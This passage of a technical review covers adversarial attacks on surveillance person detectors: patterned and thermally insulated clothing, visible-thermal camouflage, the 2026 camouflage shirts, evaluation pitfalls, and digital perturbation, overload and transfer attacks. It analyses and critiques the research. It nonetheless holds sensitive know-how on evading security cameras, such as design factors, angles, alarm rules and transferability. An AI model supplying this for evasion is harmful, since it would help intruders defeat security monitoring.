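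In the digital test, SAC also lowered the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 89 to 48 per cent when the clothes had random colours and there was no attack. SAC probably misclassified the colourful clothes as a patch and erased part of the person. An operator who installed it could make the detector worse at finding people in patterned shirts who are not trying to evade it.

In the physical test, Zhang and colleagues used only Faster R-CNN and filmed two actors turning on the spot 4 metres from the camera. One set of clothes came from a search against the undefended detector. Another came from a search simultaneously against the undefended detector, the detector with FNC and the detector with adversarial training. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer, at a threshold of 0.5.

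| Defence | Clothes computed for the undefended detector | Clothes computed for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD | 25% | 70% |
| UDF | 73% | 81% |
| LGS | 28% | 83% |
| Jedi | 79% | 88% |
| APE | 92% | 95% |
| SAC | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | 96% | 96% |
| FNC | 95% | 98% |

Miss rates with SAC and NAPGuard were exactly the same as with no defence, and this was also true for two further sets of clothes. Both networks had been trained to find patches, and they evidently found nothing on these clothes that they could usefully remove. IDBD and LGS worked fairly well against the first set but not the second, even though neither was used in the search for the second. Keeping the choice of defence secret may therefore not protect an operator.

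In the digital test, Jedi was the best of the nine defences against the same combined pattern, with an average precision of 17 per cent, but it came only fifth with real clothes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its digital result depended on the imperfect realism of the rendering. Rankings based on simulated images are therefore a poor guide to which defence to buy.

The word "breaks" in the title needs some qualification. The detector with adversarial training still reported the wearer in about a third of the frames, which might be enough to raise an alarm. A box in the wrong place also counted as a miss. Most defences did best when the actor stood side-on. The best defence's miss rate, averaged over all angles, was only slightly above 20 per cent at some distances, but every defence missed the actor more than 80 per cent of the time from directly in front. An intruder who walks straight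 towards the camera therefore has a better chance of going undetected than one who crosses its view, and adding a second camera at a right angle would probably help more than several of the defences in the table.

The sample was small. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests each was calculated from 128 frames. There were only two actors, both at least 178 centimetres tall. The physical results include no miss rate for ordinary clothes. The attackers had full knowledge of the underlying detector and two of its defended versions. Every defence in the physical test protected Faster R-CNN, so the experiment shows that the attack transfers between defences, but not whether the same clothes would work on a commercial product with a different detector.

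### Why size matters

Erasing a small adversarial patch leaves most of the body visible, and the detector can recognise a person from what remains. If the pattern covers a shirt and trousers, erasing all of it leaves only the head, hands and shoes, so the defence itself would hide the person from the detector.

Defenses that look for outliers also work less well against large patterns. A small patch has to produce very large internal values to outweigh the normal parts of the person around it, and a filter such as FNC cuts these values off. A pattern that covers the body has little normal surface to outweigh, so it can presumably spread its effect over many moderate values that stay under the filter's ceiling. The results for the enlarged patch fit this explanation, though Zhang and colleagues did not test it directly. Patch detectors have a similar difficulty because they were trained on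 shapes with a distinct edge, and a garment's pattern ends only where the garment does.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows about it

The results for adversarial training show how misleading a test can be if the attacker ignores the defence. The undefended detector missed the wearer of the first set of clothes in 96 per cent of frames, and the defended detector missed the wearer in only 5 per cent. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the same search against the defended detector, the resulting clothes hid their wearer from it in 77 per cent of frames. This adaptive attack required only access to the defended model.

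In the experiment with larger patches, too, testing only with patches computed for the undefended detector would have been misleading. FNC kept average precision above 60 per cent against those patches at every size, which would have wrongly suggested that size made no difference.

If a defence fails against an old pattern, it can be rejected without an adaptive attack, but success shows only that it stops that pattern. Developers usually have the known patterns while building a defence, whereas a real attacker comes later and may be able to practise on the finished product. A regulator given a robustness score should therefore ask who designed the attack, whether they had the defended model, and how hard they tried to beat it. Even a good adaptive test gives only a lower limit on what attackers can do, and provable defences such as ObjectSeeker try to remove that uncertainty.

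### What a thermal camera sees

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off. It needs no lamp, works at night and sees through some fog. In the usual display, warm surfaces are bright, so a person appears as a pale figure against a darker background, and a detector trained on such images learns the shape and shading of that figure. Printed colours hardly show. (Many "night vision" security cameras work differently. They light the scene with an infrared lamp and record the reflection, so results for thermal cameras do not apply to them.)

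An attack on a thermal detector has to change the apparent temperature of the body's surface. Researchers at Tsinghua first did this in 2021 with a board of small light bulbs, and others have used heating pads, cooling pastes and insulation. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed squares of insulating material to the inside of an ordinary-looking coat. The insulation holds back body heat, so the squares look dark against the bright coat in a thermal image, but passers-by notice nothing odd. An earlier suit by the same laboratory had the insulation on the outside and took seven people 15 days to make.

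The attacker can't choose colours, so the search adjusts only the position and rotation of each square. For realism, Zhu and colleagues took thermal photographs of real clothes by day and night, indoors and outdoors, and wrapped the images around a three-dimensional model. The arrangement matters more than the amount of insulation. The effect first rose and then fell as they added squares. Their earlier work had found that completely insulated clothing had only a weak effect, perhaps because a uniformly dark person still has the outline of a person.

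Volunteers wore the coat, a coat with the same number of squares in random places, and ordinary clothes, and turned on the spot at 3, 5 and 7 metres. Zhu and colleagues took 6,000 images from 100 videos. They ran YOLOv9, which they had retrained on thermal images, at a threshold of 0.7:

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Squares in random places | 27% | 23% |
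| Squares in computed places | 80% | 77% |

This test is better controlled than most in the field, because the random coat separates the effect of the computed pattern from that of the insulation. The high threshold makes evasion easier, but the same detector missed few people in ordinary clothes.

In separate tests, the miss rate stayed above 74 per cent in sunshine, cloud and fog, and fell only from 83 to 78 per cent over five hours of wear. Crossing the arms over the chest reduced it from 81 to 61 per cent. The miss rate also dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, because the squares became too small in the image. Above about 30 degrees, the insulation is nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades. A thermal camera watching a long perimeter would probably detect an intruder in this coat well before he came within 8 metres.

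Knowing the detector also mattered. In the physical test, the coat computed for YOLOv9 hid its wearer from YOLOv8 in 50 per cent of images, but from DINO, a detector of a different design, in only 19 per cent. Zhu and colleagues then computed a second coat against three detectors together, none of them YOLOv8 or DINO. This coat hid its wearer from YOLOv8 in 68 per cent of images and from DINO in 57 per cent.

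They also tried a range of defences on simulated images. Adversarial training helped most, but it lowered the attack's success rate only from 86 to 75 per cent. In a related defence, they added images with randomly placed dark squares to the training set, but limited these to one image in ten because a higher share lowered average precision on normal images by more than 10 points. The operator of such a detector would accept more missed detections every night in exchange for some protection against a rare attack.

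### Combining visible and thermal cameras

A print that fools a visible-light camera is nearly invisible to a thermal one, and insulation inside a coat doesn't change how the coat looks in visible light. Installing both kinds of camera therefore seems a natural defense. Several groups have tried to defeat the combination, at first with flat patches that worked only within about 30 degrees of head-on.

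Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, present a black T-shirt with a heating layer. When the wearer switches it on, the black dye turns transparent within 50 seconds and reveals a printed pattern, while the warm area forms a shape in the thermal image. They report a success rate above 80 per cent in physical tests, but support it only with pictures from a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street, without counts by detector or distance. In digital tests, the patch removed 38 to 54 per cent of detections on the visible INRIA images, depending on the detector, and 80 to 89 per cent on one set of infrared images. Physical attacks usually do worse than their digital versions, so a rate above 80 per cent for visible cameras would be surprising. The pictures also suggest that the shirt works only within about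 35 degrees of head-on.

The most detailed evidence again comes from the Tsinghua laboratory. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made a shirt and trousers on which every spot is either printed fabric or thin metal film. The film appears dark to the thermal camera, but its visible colour is fixed, so a spot covered in film cannot also have a printed colour. The visible and thermal patterns therefore had to be designed together. In each round, the program fixed the choice of material on a random part of the clothes and improved the colours there, while reconsidering the material everywhere else. An earlier design covered the print with a transparent film, which blocked 30 per cent of the light and dulled the colours.

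Systems that use both cameras can merge the images before detection (early fusion), the detector's internal values (mid fusion) or the finished detections (late fusion), or they can run two independent detectors. Zhu and colleagues tested all four arrangements with a threshold of 0.6. They collected 5,220 pairs of images of five volunteers, indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances from 2 to 15 metres.

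| Arrangement | Missed in ordinary clothes | Missed in adversarial clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15% | 74% |
| Mid fusion | 20% | 77% |
| Late fusion | 15% | 79% |
| Independent detector, visible | 9% | 61% |
| Independent detector, thermal | 12% | 64% |

The clothes succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time on average in simulation, but 71 per cent in physical tests. Despite this drop, none of the arrangements removed the weakness, and merging the cameras gave no apparent protection. The merged systems missed the wearer more often than either independent detector did, but they also missed more people in ordinary clothes and used different networks, so merging itself may not be the cause.

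With independent detectors, the operator can choose whether an alarm requires a detection from either one or from both, a choice the table does not show. If the visible detector misses the wearer in 61 per cent of frames and the thermal one in 64, both miss him in at least 25 and at most 61 per cent of frames. An alarm that fires when either detector reports a person would therefore miss him no more often than the better detector does, and possibly much less often, but it would also raise the false alarms of both. An alarm that requires both detectors to agree would have fewer false alarms but would miss the wearer in at least 64 per cent of frames.

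The arrangement also affects how much the attacker needs to know. In simulation, clothes computed for any one of the merged systems fooled the independent pair in at most 1 per cent of images. A single set computed for all four arrangements fooled the pair in 96 per cent of images. The same set fooled four other systems, which were not used in the search, in 76 to 99 per cent. Zhu and colleagues tested those clothes against eight defences, and at least 70 per cent of the attacks still succeeded.

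A second camera thus makes the attack harder mainly at the design stage. The attacker must build matched visible and thermal models and run the search against suitable detectors, though Zhu and colleagues have published their code. The fabric and film are cheap, and a tailor can assemble the clothes. An opportunist is unlikely to do the design work, but somebody planning a valuable burglary might. If neither detector found a person, police therefore could not treat that as proof that nobody was there.

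## The camouflage shirts of 2026: what a demonstration proves

In August 2026, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert presented Digital Camouflage, a short-sleeved shirt covered in blurred green and pink shapes. He designed it in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy Berlin square, where software is meant to sort passers-by's behaviour into normal and suspicious. *Digital Camouflage* (2026), the project's own description, states that the shirt makes its wearer effectively invisible to the machine, but concedes that no pattern can defeat every system in all conditions and that outsiders cannot check how any particular government system reacts.

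Weckert tested his pattern against a YOLO detector and kept changing it until the confidence score for a person wearing it fell below the threshold. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, quotes him as saying that he cannot claim the shirt works at Kottbusser Tor, because the police have not disclosed which software they use. He also plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, so he evidently doesn't expect the current pattern to keep working.

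Many headlines claimed more than Weckert did. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* opens by describing a shirt that AI video systems cannot detect, then names YOLO as the only system on which he tested it. Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*, published in 2019 after the KU Leuven patch became popular online, generalised in the other direction. A test on one detector supports neither headline.

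### What the reporters saw

Koebler stood in front of Weckert's camera, and a box labelled "PERSON" appeared around him on a screen. When he held the shirt up in front of himself, the box disappeared. It came back when he pulled the shirt away and disappeared when he raised it again.

The repetition makes it unlikely that the detector lost him by chance. It doesn't show that the pattern was responsible, because a shirt held at arm's length also covers the chest, the waist and part of the arms, and Koebler does not mention trying a plain shirt. He also wasn't wearing the patterned shirt, so the cloth did not fold around him as it would on a walker. Even if the two attempts had been independent, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

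Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* reports repeating the result with a similar detector that runs in a web browser. The detector marked the people in the background but not the man in the shirt at the front. This is slightly better evidence in one respect, because those detections show that the detector was working. However, the test apparently used a photograph, and a designer naturally publishes photographs in which the shirt works.

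Weckert told Dezeen that the strong colour changes drown out the weaker signs of a person, while the overlapping shapes break up the body's outline. He may be right, but this kind of search finds patterns that lower the score without showing why. Neither demonstration separates the effects of colour, shape and simple covering from one another.

### Swearingen's 31 million simulated tests

Bill Swearingen, a security specialist in Kansas City, has tested far more patterns. In June 2026 he described his project, noRecognition, to Wilmore (*No Recognition*, 2026). His program starts with images of people in plain clothes, replaces the clothing with a generated pattern and measures how several detectors respond. Most of this work took place in simulation. He had run 31.7 million digital tests by August, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments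 scramble them all?* (2026).

*Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*, a newsletter article, summarises Swearingen's published results. His patterns prevented detection in 90 per cent of cases with a common person detector and in 61.7 per cent with a detector taken from a real surveillance camera. He labels nearly all of these figures as simulated. The printing and the camera were simulated too, and he leaves tests with real fabric, lenses and light to a later phase. He compares each pattern with a plain black panel of the same size to separate the pattern's effect from that of merely covering the body. Weckert's demonstration lacked this control.

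Choosing the best of many patterns can inflate the reported success rate. Suppose that 1,000 patterns each hide a person in exactly half of all images, and a program tries each pattern on 20 images. About six patterns will succeed in 16 or more by luck. Someone who reported the best of them at 80 per cent would be overstating its true rate of 50 per cent. Testing the winners again on new images corrects this, so Swearingen's percentages are convincing only to the extent that he did so.

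Swearingen tested one of his patterns publicly at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot reports that he and a media company covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with the pattern and drove the car past a camera made by Flock, an American surveillance company. He said this proved that the pattern worked. A car is rigid and has a far larger printable surface than a person, so the result is little evidence that a hoodie would work. Even so, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for his clothes by 4 September, as Green (2026) notes in *The Camouflage Hoodie*.

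### Hiding a body and hiding a face

Press reports often describe these clothes as protection against face recognition. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* opens by claiming that the right garment can make its wearer invisible to face recognition software, but later quotes a warning that tests on one object detector cannot prove this. Swearingen added to the confusion by asking, in the title of his talk at Black Hat, another security conference in Las Vegas, whether a pattern on clothing could fool facial recognition. But the notes to his Shared Security Podcast interview, *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, describe person detection and face recognition as different problems.

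In *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*, Price lists three stages at which Swearingen's patterns are supposed to cause failures: person detection, face detection and identity matching. If a system looks for faces only inside the boxes of detected people, hiding the body also protects the wearer's identity. But many systems can search the whole image for faces, in which case a shirt that prevents person detection leaves the face exposed. Swearingen told Wilmore that the software sometimes finds a person but misses the face, and sometimes misses the whole person.

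Weckert's shirt leaves the head uncovered, and he tested it with an object detector, so his evidence concerns only person detection. This is the relevant function for the system at Kottbusser Tor, if his description of it is correct, because software that classifies behaviour has to find people first. He has offered no evidence that the shirt would prevent someone at a protest from being identified. Even if the software doesn't detect the wearer, the camera still records them, and an officer can identify them from the video later.

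The security writer Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater", a measure that makes people feel safer without protecting them. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) argues that nobody has reason to trust the technology without serious testing. The same standard applies to the cameras, since the operators of a police system have no evidence that it resists patterned clothes until someone tests it against them.

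### From one detector to an unknown one

Weckert's demonstration shows that one detector can miss a person behind one shirt. Deployed cameras would miss the wearer only if the pattern transfers to their software, works at their distances and angles, in their light and after their image processing, and keeps working for as long as the wearer is in view.

Swearingen's experience suggests that patterns don't transfer easily between detectors. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he had tried and considered beating a single model a solved problem. He was still looking for one pattern that works across many, and none of his patterns defeated all eleven of his detectors at once. The first thermal coat of Zhu and colleagues had the same weakness.

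Price writes that Swearingen tests the same model architectures that run inside police body cameras and commercial face recognition services. An architecture is only the design of a network. Two companies can train the same design on different images and get detectors with different weaknesses, so fooling a published YOLO model is weak evidence that the same shirt would fool a product with a YOLO design.

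Extracting the trained model from a real camera removes this uncertainty. Green reports that Swearingen examined the model file from Flock's cameras, which read number plates. An attacker who can buy or steal a device may therefore not have to guess, and keeping its supplier secret protects a police force less than it might expect. But the secrecy does prevent independent researchers from checking the system lawfully.

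Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tried to design patches that work on detectors unknown to the attacker. They argue that earlier attacks usually target a single part of the detector, so the other parts can compensate. They therefore searched for patches that lower the confidence scores, push the boxes away from the person and disturb the step that removes duplicate boxes. They also kept the patches' colours within a range that should survive different cameras and light.

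Yan and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods across several detectors. They assume an attacker who sees only the target's final detections, but their search follows a gradient, which requires access to the internals of at least one detector. That assumption presumably applies to the detectors on which they tested the finished patch.

Two parts of their method, misplacing the detector's boxes and disrupting the step that removes overlapping ones, would help an intruder less than the reported success suggests. A misplaced box can still raise an alarm. Disrupting the removal step does not hide anyone by itself, because the highest-scoring box in a cluster always survives that step.

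### Distance, angle and the camera's own processing

In physical tests, Yan and colleagues used patches 24 centimetres across, which worked best 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera. Few surveillance cameras are that close to the people they film. A standing adult's chest is about 1.3 metres above the ground, so a camera mounted at 4 metres is at least 2.7 metres from it, even when the person is directly underneath. If the person stands 2.7 metres away along the ground, the camera looks down at the chest at 45 degrees, and a print there appears about 30 per cent shorter than it is.

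The camera's software removes more detail. A detector commonly shrinks each frame before processing it, for example from 1,920 pixels wide to 640. A man who was 300 pixels tall in the original frame is then 100 pixels tall, and a 24-centimetre patch on his chest is about 13 pixels across. Video compression and automatic exposure also alter the colours. A designer who feeds video from his own webcam directly into YOLO may not test any of these effects.

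Shrinking an image mixes neighbouring colours, so a fine black and white check turns grey. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues reduce this effect by building the patch from irregular blocks, each a single colour. The search for an effective patch adjusts both the borders and the colours of the blocks, so that the patch relies on structure coarse enough to survive shrinking. More blocks generally make an attack stronger at close range but less robust to changes in the image.

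Bagley and colleagues also wanted a fairer way to compare patches, because two volunteers never stand in quite the same way and two prints of one pattern differ slightly. They put life-size cardboard figures in front of the camera and displayed the patches on a digital screen, whose position, size and angle they could control. This let them change the pattern while keeping the figure's pose and the patch's placement the same, so if one patch does better than another, the pattern is the likely reason.

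The protocol is good for ranking patterns but less useful for predicting how a shirt will perform. A screen emits its own light and can show colours that dyes can't reproduce, and a cardboard figure doesn't bend or move its arms as a person does. A cautious tester would use tests on cardboard figures to select a pattern, then print it on a shirt and test it again on walking people.

Researchers can test many more conditions in simulation than in any physical test. PADetBench, a benchmark for physical attacks on detectors, lets them change one condition at a time in simulated scenes. AdvScene, from May 2026, varies the view of one fixed patch in a reconstructed scene. Keeping the patch fixed matters because an intruder wears the same shirt from every angle. A pattern with a high average success rate may still fail to hide him at the angle from which the camera first sees him. The clothing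 tests of Zhang and colleagues showed, however, that simulated results need physical confirmation.

### What changes over hundreds of frames

Suppose a shirt makes a detector miss its wearer in 90 per cent of frames, which would be an excellent result in most of the studies above. The wearer crosses a yard in four seconds, or 100 frames. If the frames were independent, the detector would miss him in all 100 with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, and a system that raised an alarm after any five detections would catch him about 98 per cent of the time.

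The chance of an alarm depends heavily on the alarm rule. If the tracker confirmed a new person only after three detections in a row, someone wearing the same shirt would trigger an alarm on only about 8 per cent of crossings. Operators add such conditions to suppress brief false alarms, but this can also make evasion easier.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because misses caused by clothing tend to cluster. As a rough model, suppose the crossing consists of several stretches, and within each the detector either reports him in every frame or misses him in every frame. The chance of a miss is 90 per cent for each stretch.

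| How the 100 frames behave | Chance that the detector never reports him |
|---|---|
| 100 independent frames | 0.003% |
| 20 stretches of 5 frames | 12% |
| 4 stretches of 25 frames | 66% |
| One stretch of 100 frames | 90% |

The average miss rate per frame is 90 per cent in every row, so a published average cannot show whether someone wearing the shirt could cross a yard undetected. The tester needs to record when the misses occurred and whether they were clustered.

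Movement helps the defender again, because it changes the distance and angle. If the detector's miss rates over four stretches of the man's approach are 20, 70, 95 and 95 per cent, the average is 70 per cent, but his chance of passing all four undetected is only 13 per cent, mainly because the pattern is too small to work at the start. A camera with a long view of an open field would benefit from this, but one above a doorway, where people appear suddenly at close range and facing the lens, might never see him from far enough away for the pattern to fail.

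The 98 per cent figure that Gu and colleagues cite for attacks on trackers depends on how the misses are distributed and on how long the tracker retains a person it no longer detects, so it is not a general safety margin. Dela Cruz and colleagues' warning against relying on frame-by-frame benchmarks applies equally to pattern designers and camera manufacturers.

A shirt might also disrupt a system without hiding its wearer. Suppose that a loitering alarm requires one unbroken track of 60 seconds, and the tracker drops anyone it has not matched for one second. If the detector missed the wearer in 90 per cent of frames, with each miss independent of the others, gaps of that length would occur about 11 times a minute. The system would register a series of brief visitors, and the alarm would probably never sound. Trackers that compare people's appearance can join these fragments, but only if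 they have been set up to do so. Broken tracks could matter more than complete invisibility for software that analyses behaviour over time, as at Kottbusser Tor.

### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers usually summarise an attack by its success rate, but they define success differently. In an invented test with 100 frames per condition, the detector reports the person in 90 frames when he wears a plain shirt, in 70 when he holds a plain panel over it, and in 40 when he holds a patterned panel of the same size. In 15 of those 40 frames, it puts the box in the wrong place.

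| Definition of success | Result for the pattern |
|---|---|
| No correctly placed box | 75% |
| No box for the person at all | 60% |
| Additional misses compared with the plain shirt | 50 points |
| Additional misses compared with the plain panel | 30 points |

All four results describe the same footage. The highest figure includes misplaced boxes, as did the physical tests of Cheng and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. The lowest isolates the effect of the computed pattern, so it is the best measure of the design. The 60 per cent figure is closest to what a guard sees on the screen in a single frame. But if the alarm needs only five detections, the 40 reports are enough to trigger it and the attack has failed completely.

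Setting a high threshold, leaving out failed takes, or counting only the distances at which the pattern works raises the success rate further. These choices are honest if the researcher states them, but a buyer or a police force cannot compare two success rates without knowing which of these choices each one reflects.

### What a physical test has to report

Researchers raised similar complaints before the 2026 shirts. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) examined how earlier studies had tested adversarial hats, clothing and eyewear on people. According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), the researchers wanted future tests to account for height, weight, body shape and mobility aids, to use varied places and viewpoints, and to document the methods so that others could repeat them. A pattern fitted to a tall,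 slim man may sit differently on someone who is short or uses a wheelchair.

Together with the problems above, this gives a fairly short list of what a reader needs in order to repeat a test or judge it:

- the detector's version, trained model, input size and threshold, and whether the designer used that detector to make the pattern
- the camera, its height and settings, and any compression or resizing of the video
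- the number of people, their builds and how the garment fitted them
- the routes they walked, with the distances, angles and light along the way
- results for ordinary clothes, and for a plain and a random pattern of the same size, from the same session
- the number of separate walks, including failures, and a record of detections over time for each one
- the definition of success, and whether the tracker and alarm rule would have raised an alarm

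The number of separate walks matters more than the number of frames. A video of one person turning on the spot can supply 1,000 frames, but they all show the same person in the same garment under the same light. Ten successful evasions in ten independent walks would support a success rate of at least 74 per cent under those conditions, with 95 per cent confidence. Two thousand frames from two walks would support a much weaker claim.

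Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their software on them. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect the wearers, but it prevents outsiders from repeating his best results. An independent laboratory could test the clothes under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the measurements.

The police in Berlin could do the same with their cameras. An independent tester could send volunteers across Kottbusser Tor in ordinary shirts, in Weckert's shirt and in shirts with a random print, then compare the system's logs with the video. The police could publish the counts without naming the manufacturer. The shirt gives the police a reason to check their system, but until someone runs such a test, they won't know how often the system would miss a person wearing it.

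## Digital attacks on the video stream

An attacker who changes the image data after capture can alter every pixel, including those showing the street behind the person, and doesn't have to allow for folds in a shirt or changing light.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) compares four digital attacks on seven detectors under the same conditions. The test photographs show people, vehicles, animals and many other kinds of object, so the results describe how these detectors perform in general, not just on people.

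### Bounded perturbations and how to find them

Digital attacks usually have to be faint enough for someone watching the video to notice nothing. Researchers express this as a bounded perturbation. If δ is the list of changes to an image's colour values, the attacker may use any δ in which no single change exceeds a budget ε:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The standard way to find a harmful δ is projected gradient descent. The program calculates how each colour value affects the detector's score, as in the search for a printed patch. It moves every value by the same small step in the direction that lowers the score. The projection then pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid range from 0 to 255.

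A hypothetical detector whose input is only four grey pixels illustrates the procedure. The budget is 8 brightness levels and the step is 3.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Person score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one level brighter | +0.010 | −0.008 | +0.004 | −0.006 | |
| Original image | 120 | 90 | 200 | 252 | 0.620 |
| After round 1 | 117 | 93 | 197 | 255 | 0.536 |
| After round 2 | 114 | 96 | 194 | 255 | 0.470 |
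| After round 3 | 112 | 98 | 192 | 255 | 0.426 |

Pixel 4 stops at 255 because that is the maximum brightness. In round 3, pixel 1 would have reached 111, which is 9 levels from its original value, so the program set it to 112 instead. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector no longer reports the person after two rounds. In a real network, the effect of each pixel changes as the image changes, so the program recalculates the gradient in every round.

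Real pixels have far smaller effects, but there are many more of them. An image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 colour values. If changing any one of these values by one level shifted the score by only one ten-millionth, an attack with a budget of 8 levels per value could lower the score by 0.42. Random noise of the same strength changes the score much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

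### Why a detector is a different target from a classifier

To hide a person from a detector, an attack must suppress a whole cluster of boxes. If it removes only the strongest box, the duplicate-removal step keeps the next strongest. Winter and colleagues list three terms in a detector's training loss, which penalise naming the object wrongly, misplacing the box and misjudging whether the box contains an object. An attacker can target any of them.

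Attackers generally target the candidate boxes before duplicate removal, because keeping or deleting a box is all-or-nothing and gives no useful gradient. An attacker who wants false detections can also exploit duplicate removal. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Daedalus that shrinks the boxes until they no longer overlap, so the software doesn't remove them as duplicates.

### Measuring how visible an attack is

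Two attacks with the same stated budget, ε, may change an image by different amounts. Winter and colleagues found that ε limits the total change in EBAD but only the change per round in CAA, so the total change in CAA can exceed ε. Both attacks make detectors mislabel objects. OSFD, which distorts the features that a detector extracts from an image, produced changes of up to 7 levels when its setting was 5.

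Even the true maximum change is a poor measure of what a viewer notices, since a change of 7 levels is much harder to see in a few scattered pixels than across a clear sky. Winter and colleagues therefore also used LPIPS, which measures the distance between a neural network's internal descriptions of the original and altered images. This distance agrees better with human judgements. OSFD had the smallest maximum change in the comparison, but its LPIPS distance was 0.19, against 0.11 for EBAD with a limit of 10. The researchers considered changes below 0.2 hard to see and thought those above 0.3 left visible traces, but they did not test this on viewers.

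### Making objects vanish

Many perturbations are designed for a single image. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested whether one faint overlay could hide many objects. The team used videos of military and civilian vehicles between 1,000 and 4,500 metres away, and computed the overlay with full access to a YOLOv3 detector.

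An overlay computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered the detector's mean average precision (the average over all object types) from 0.55 to 0.07 at the other distances. Random noise of the same strength left it at 0.55. Another overlay, computed from two types of vehicle, lowered the score for seven other types from 0.62 to 0.02. Differences in object size and type did little to limit these attacks.

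The camera mattered much more. An overlay made for visible-light video reduced average precision on thermal video by only 7 per cent in daytime and 2 per cent at night. But each kind of video had its own trained detector, so the experiment can't separate the camera's effect from the detector's.

The overlay's effect also depended on its strength. Without an overlay, the detector found 70 per cent of the vehicles in daytime thermal video. It found 72 per cent with a budget of 4/255 and 4 per cent with 8/255. Between these budgets, the results rose and fell, probably because each came from a separate search.

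### Inventing people and slowing the system

An attacker may not need access to a detector's internals to make it report people who aren't there. Gu and colleagues review a method that collects reusable fragments of perturbations and combines them into images in which detectors find false objects. It worked on several common detectors and on Google's commercial image recognition service, for less than a dollar per image.

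OSFD seems to make detectors report objects that aren't there as well as miss real ones. When Winter and colleagues computed the attack on YOLOv3, the share of real objects that the detector found and named correctly fell from 86 to 26 per cent. Average precision for finding objects of any kind fell further, from 80 to 5 per cent, which suggests that false detections outranked the remaining correct ones.

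Overload attacks flood the detector's duplicate-removal step with false objects to slow processing. *Overload* claimed a tenfold increase in processing time on a small Nvidia computer. *Latency NMS Attacks*, an independent re-test of such attacks, found that they did not reach their claimed slowdowns in realistic settings.

Limits inside the detector explain part of this. According to Gu and colleagues, YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000 candidates to the removal step, and YOLOv8 only 8,000. When that step ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor, attacks could delay YOLOv5 by 2 seconds but YOLOv8 by less than half a second. A separate setting limits the number of reported detections, usually to 300, but it takes effect only after the removal step and so does not reduce that step's work.

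The reporting limit restricts how many detections reach the tracker in each frame, but false tracks can still accumulate over time. In a test of an attack called SlowTrack on a small computer, the average number of tracks rose from about 20 to 1,678, and the tracking time rose from 3 to 140 milliseconds per frame. A camera running at 25 frames per second allows 40 milliseconds per frame. The attack also ruined the tracking results, so an operator would probably notice that something was wrong.

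Training can also help against overload attacks. In *Can't Slow Me Down*, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained a detector on overload images and raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second.

### Transfer from one detector to another

Most of these results assume that the attacker has the target's internals. To test transfer, Winter and colleagues computed OSFD on one detector and ran the altered images through others. The table gives the relative loss of mean average precision for six of the seven detectors:

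| Target | Computed on YOLOv3 | Computed on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 91% | 90% |
| DETR | 90% | 90% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86% | 99% |
| YOLOX | 84% | 76% |
| DINO | 27% | 40% |

DINO lost less than 5 per cent under the other three attacks. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks do not transfer to modern detectors built on transformers, networks in which each region of an image can draw on information from distant regions. Their figures support this only for DINO, which was never used to compute an attack. DETR is also a transformer detector and lost 90 per cent. Mask R-CNN did not hold up either, although the version in this test extracts its image features with a transformer.

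An attacker with access to DINO does far better. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) applied projected gradient descent to DINO's attention, the weights that determine which regions influence one another. With a budget of 8/255, the attack cut mean average precision from 56.8 to 1.44 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Winter and colleagues, because the study used different photographs and a stricter measure. The near-total loss of precision still shows that DINO did well in the transfer test because the attacks came from unsuitable detectors. That result is little evidence of how well DINO would resist someone who downloaded it.

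Small technical differences can also greatly weaken an attack. Images altered to hide objects from one implementation of YOLOv3 lowered its mean average precision from 79 to 17 per cent, but lowered another implementation's only from 76 to 67. A different attack reduced DETR's score from 80 to 13 per cent, but the score recovered to 67 when Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images to their original dimensions.

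### Adversarial training and its price

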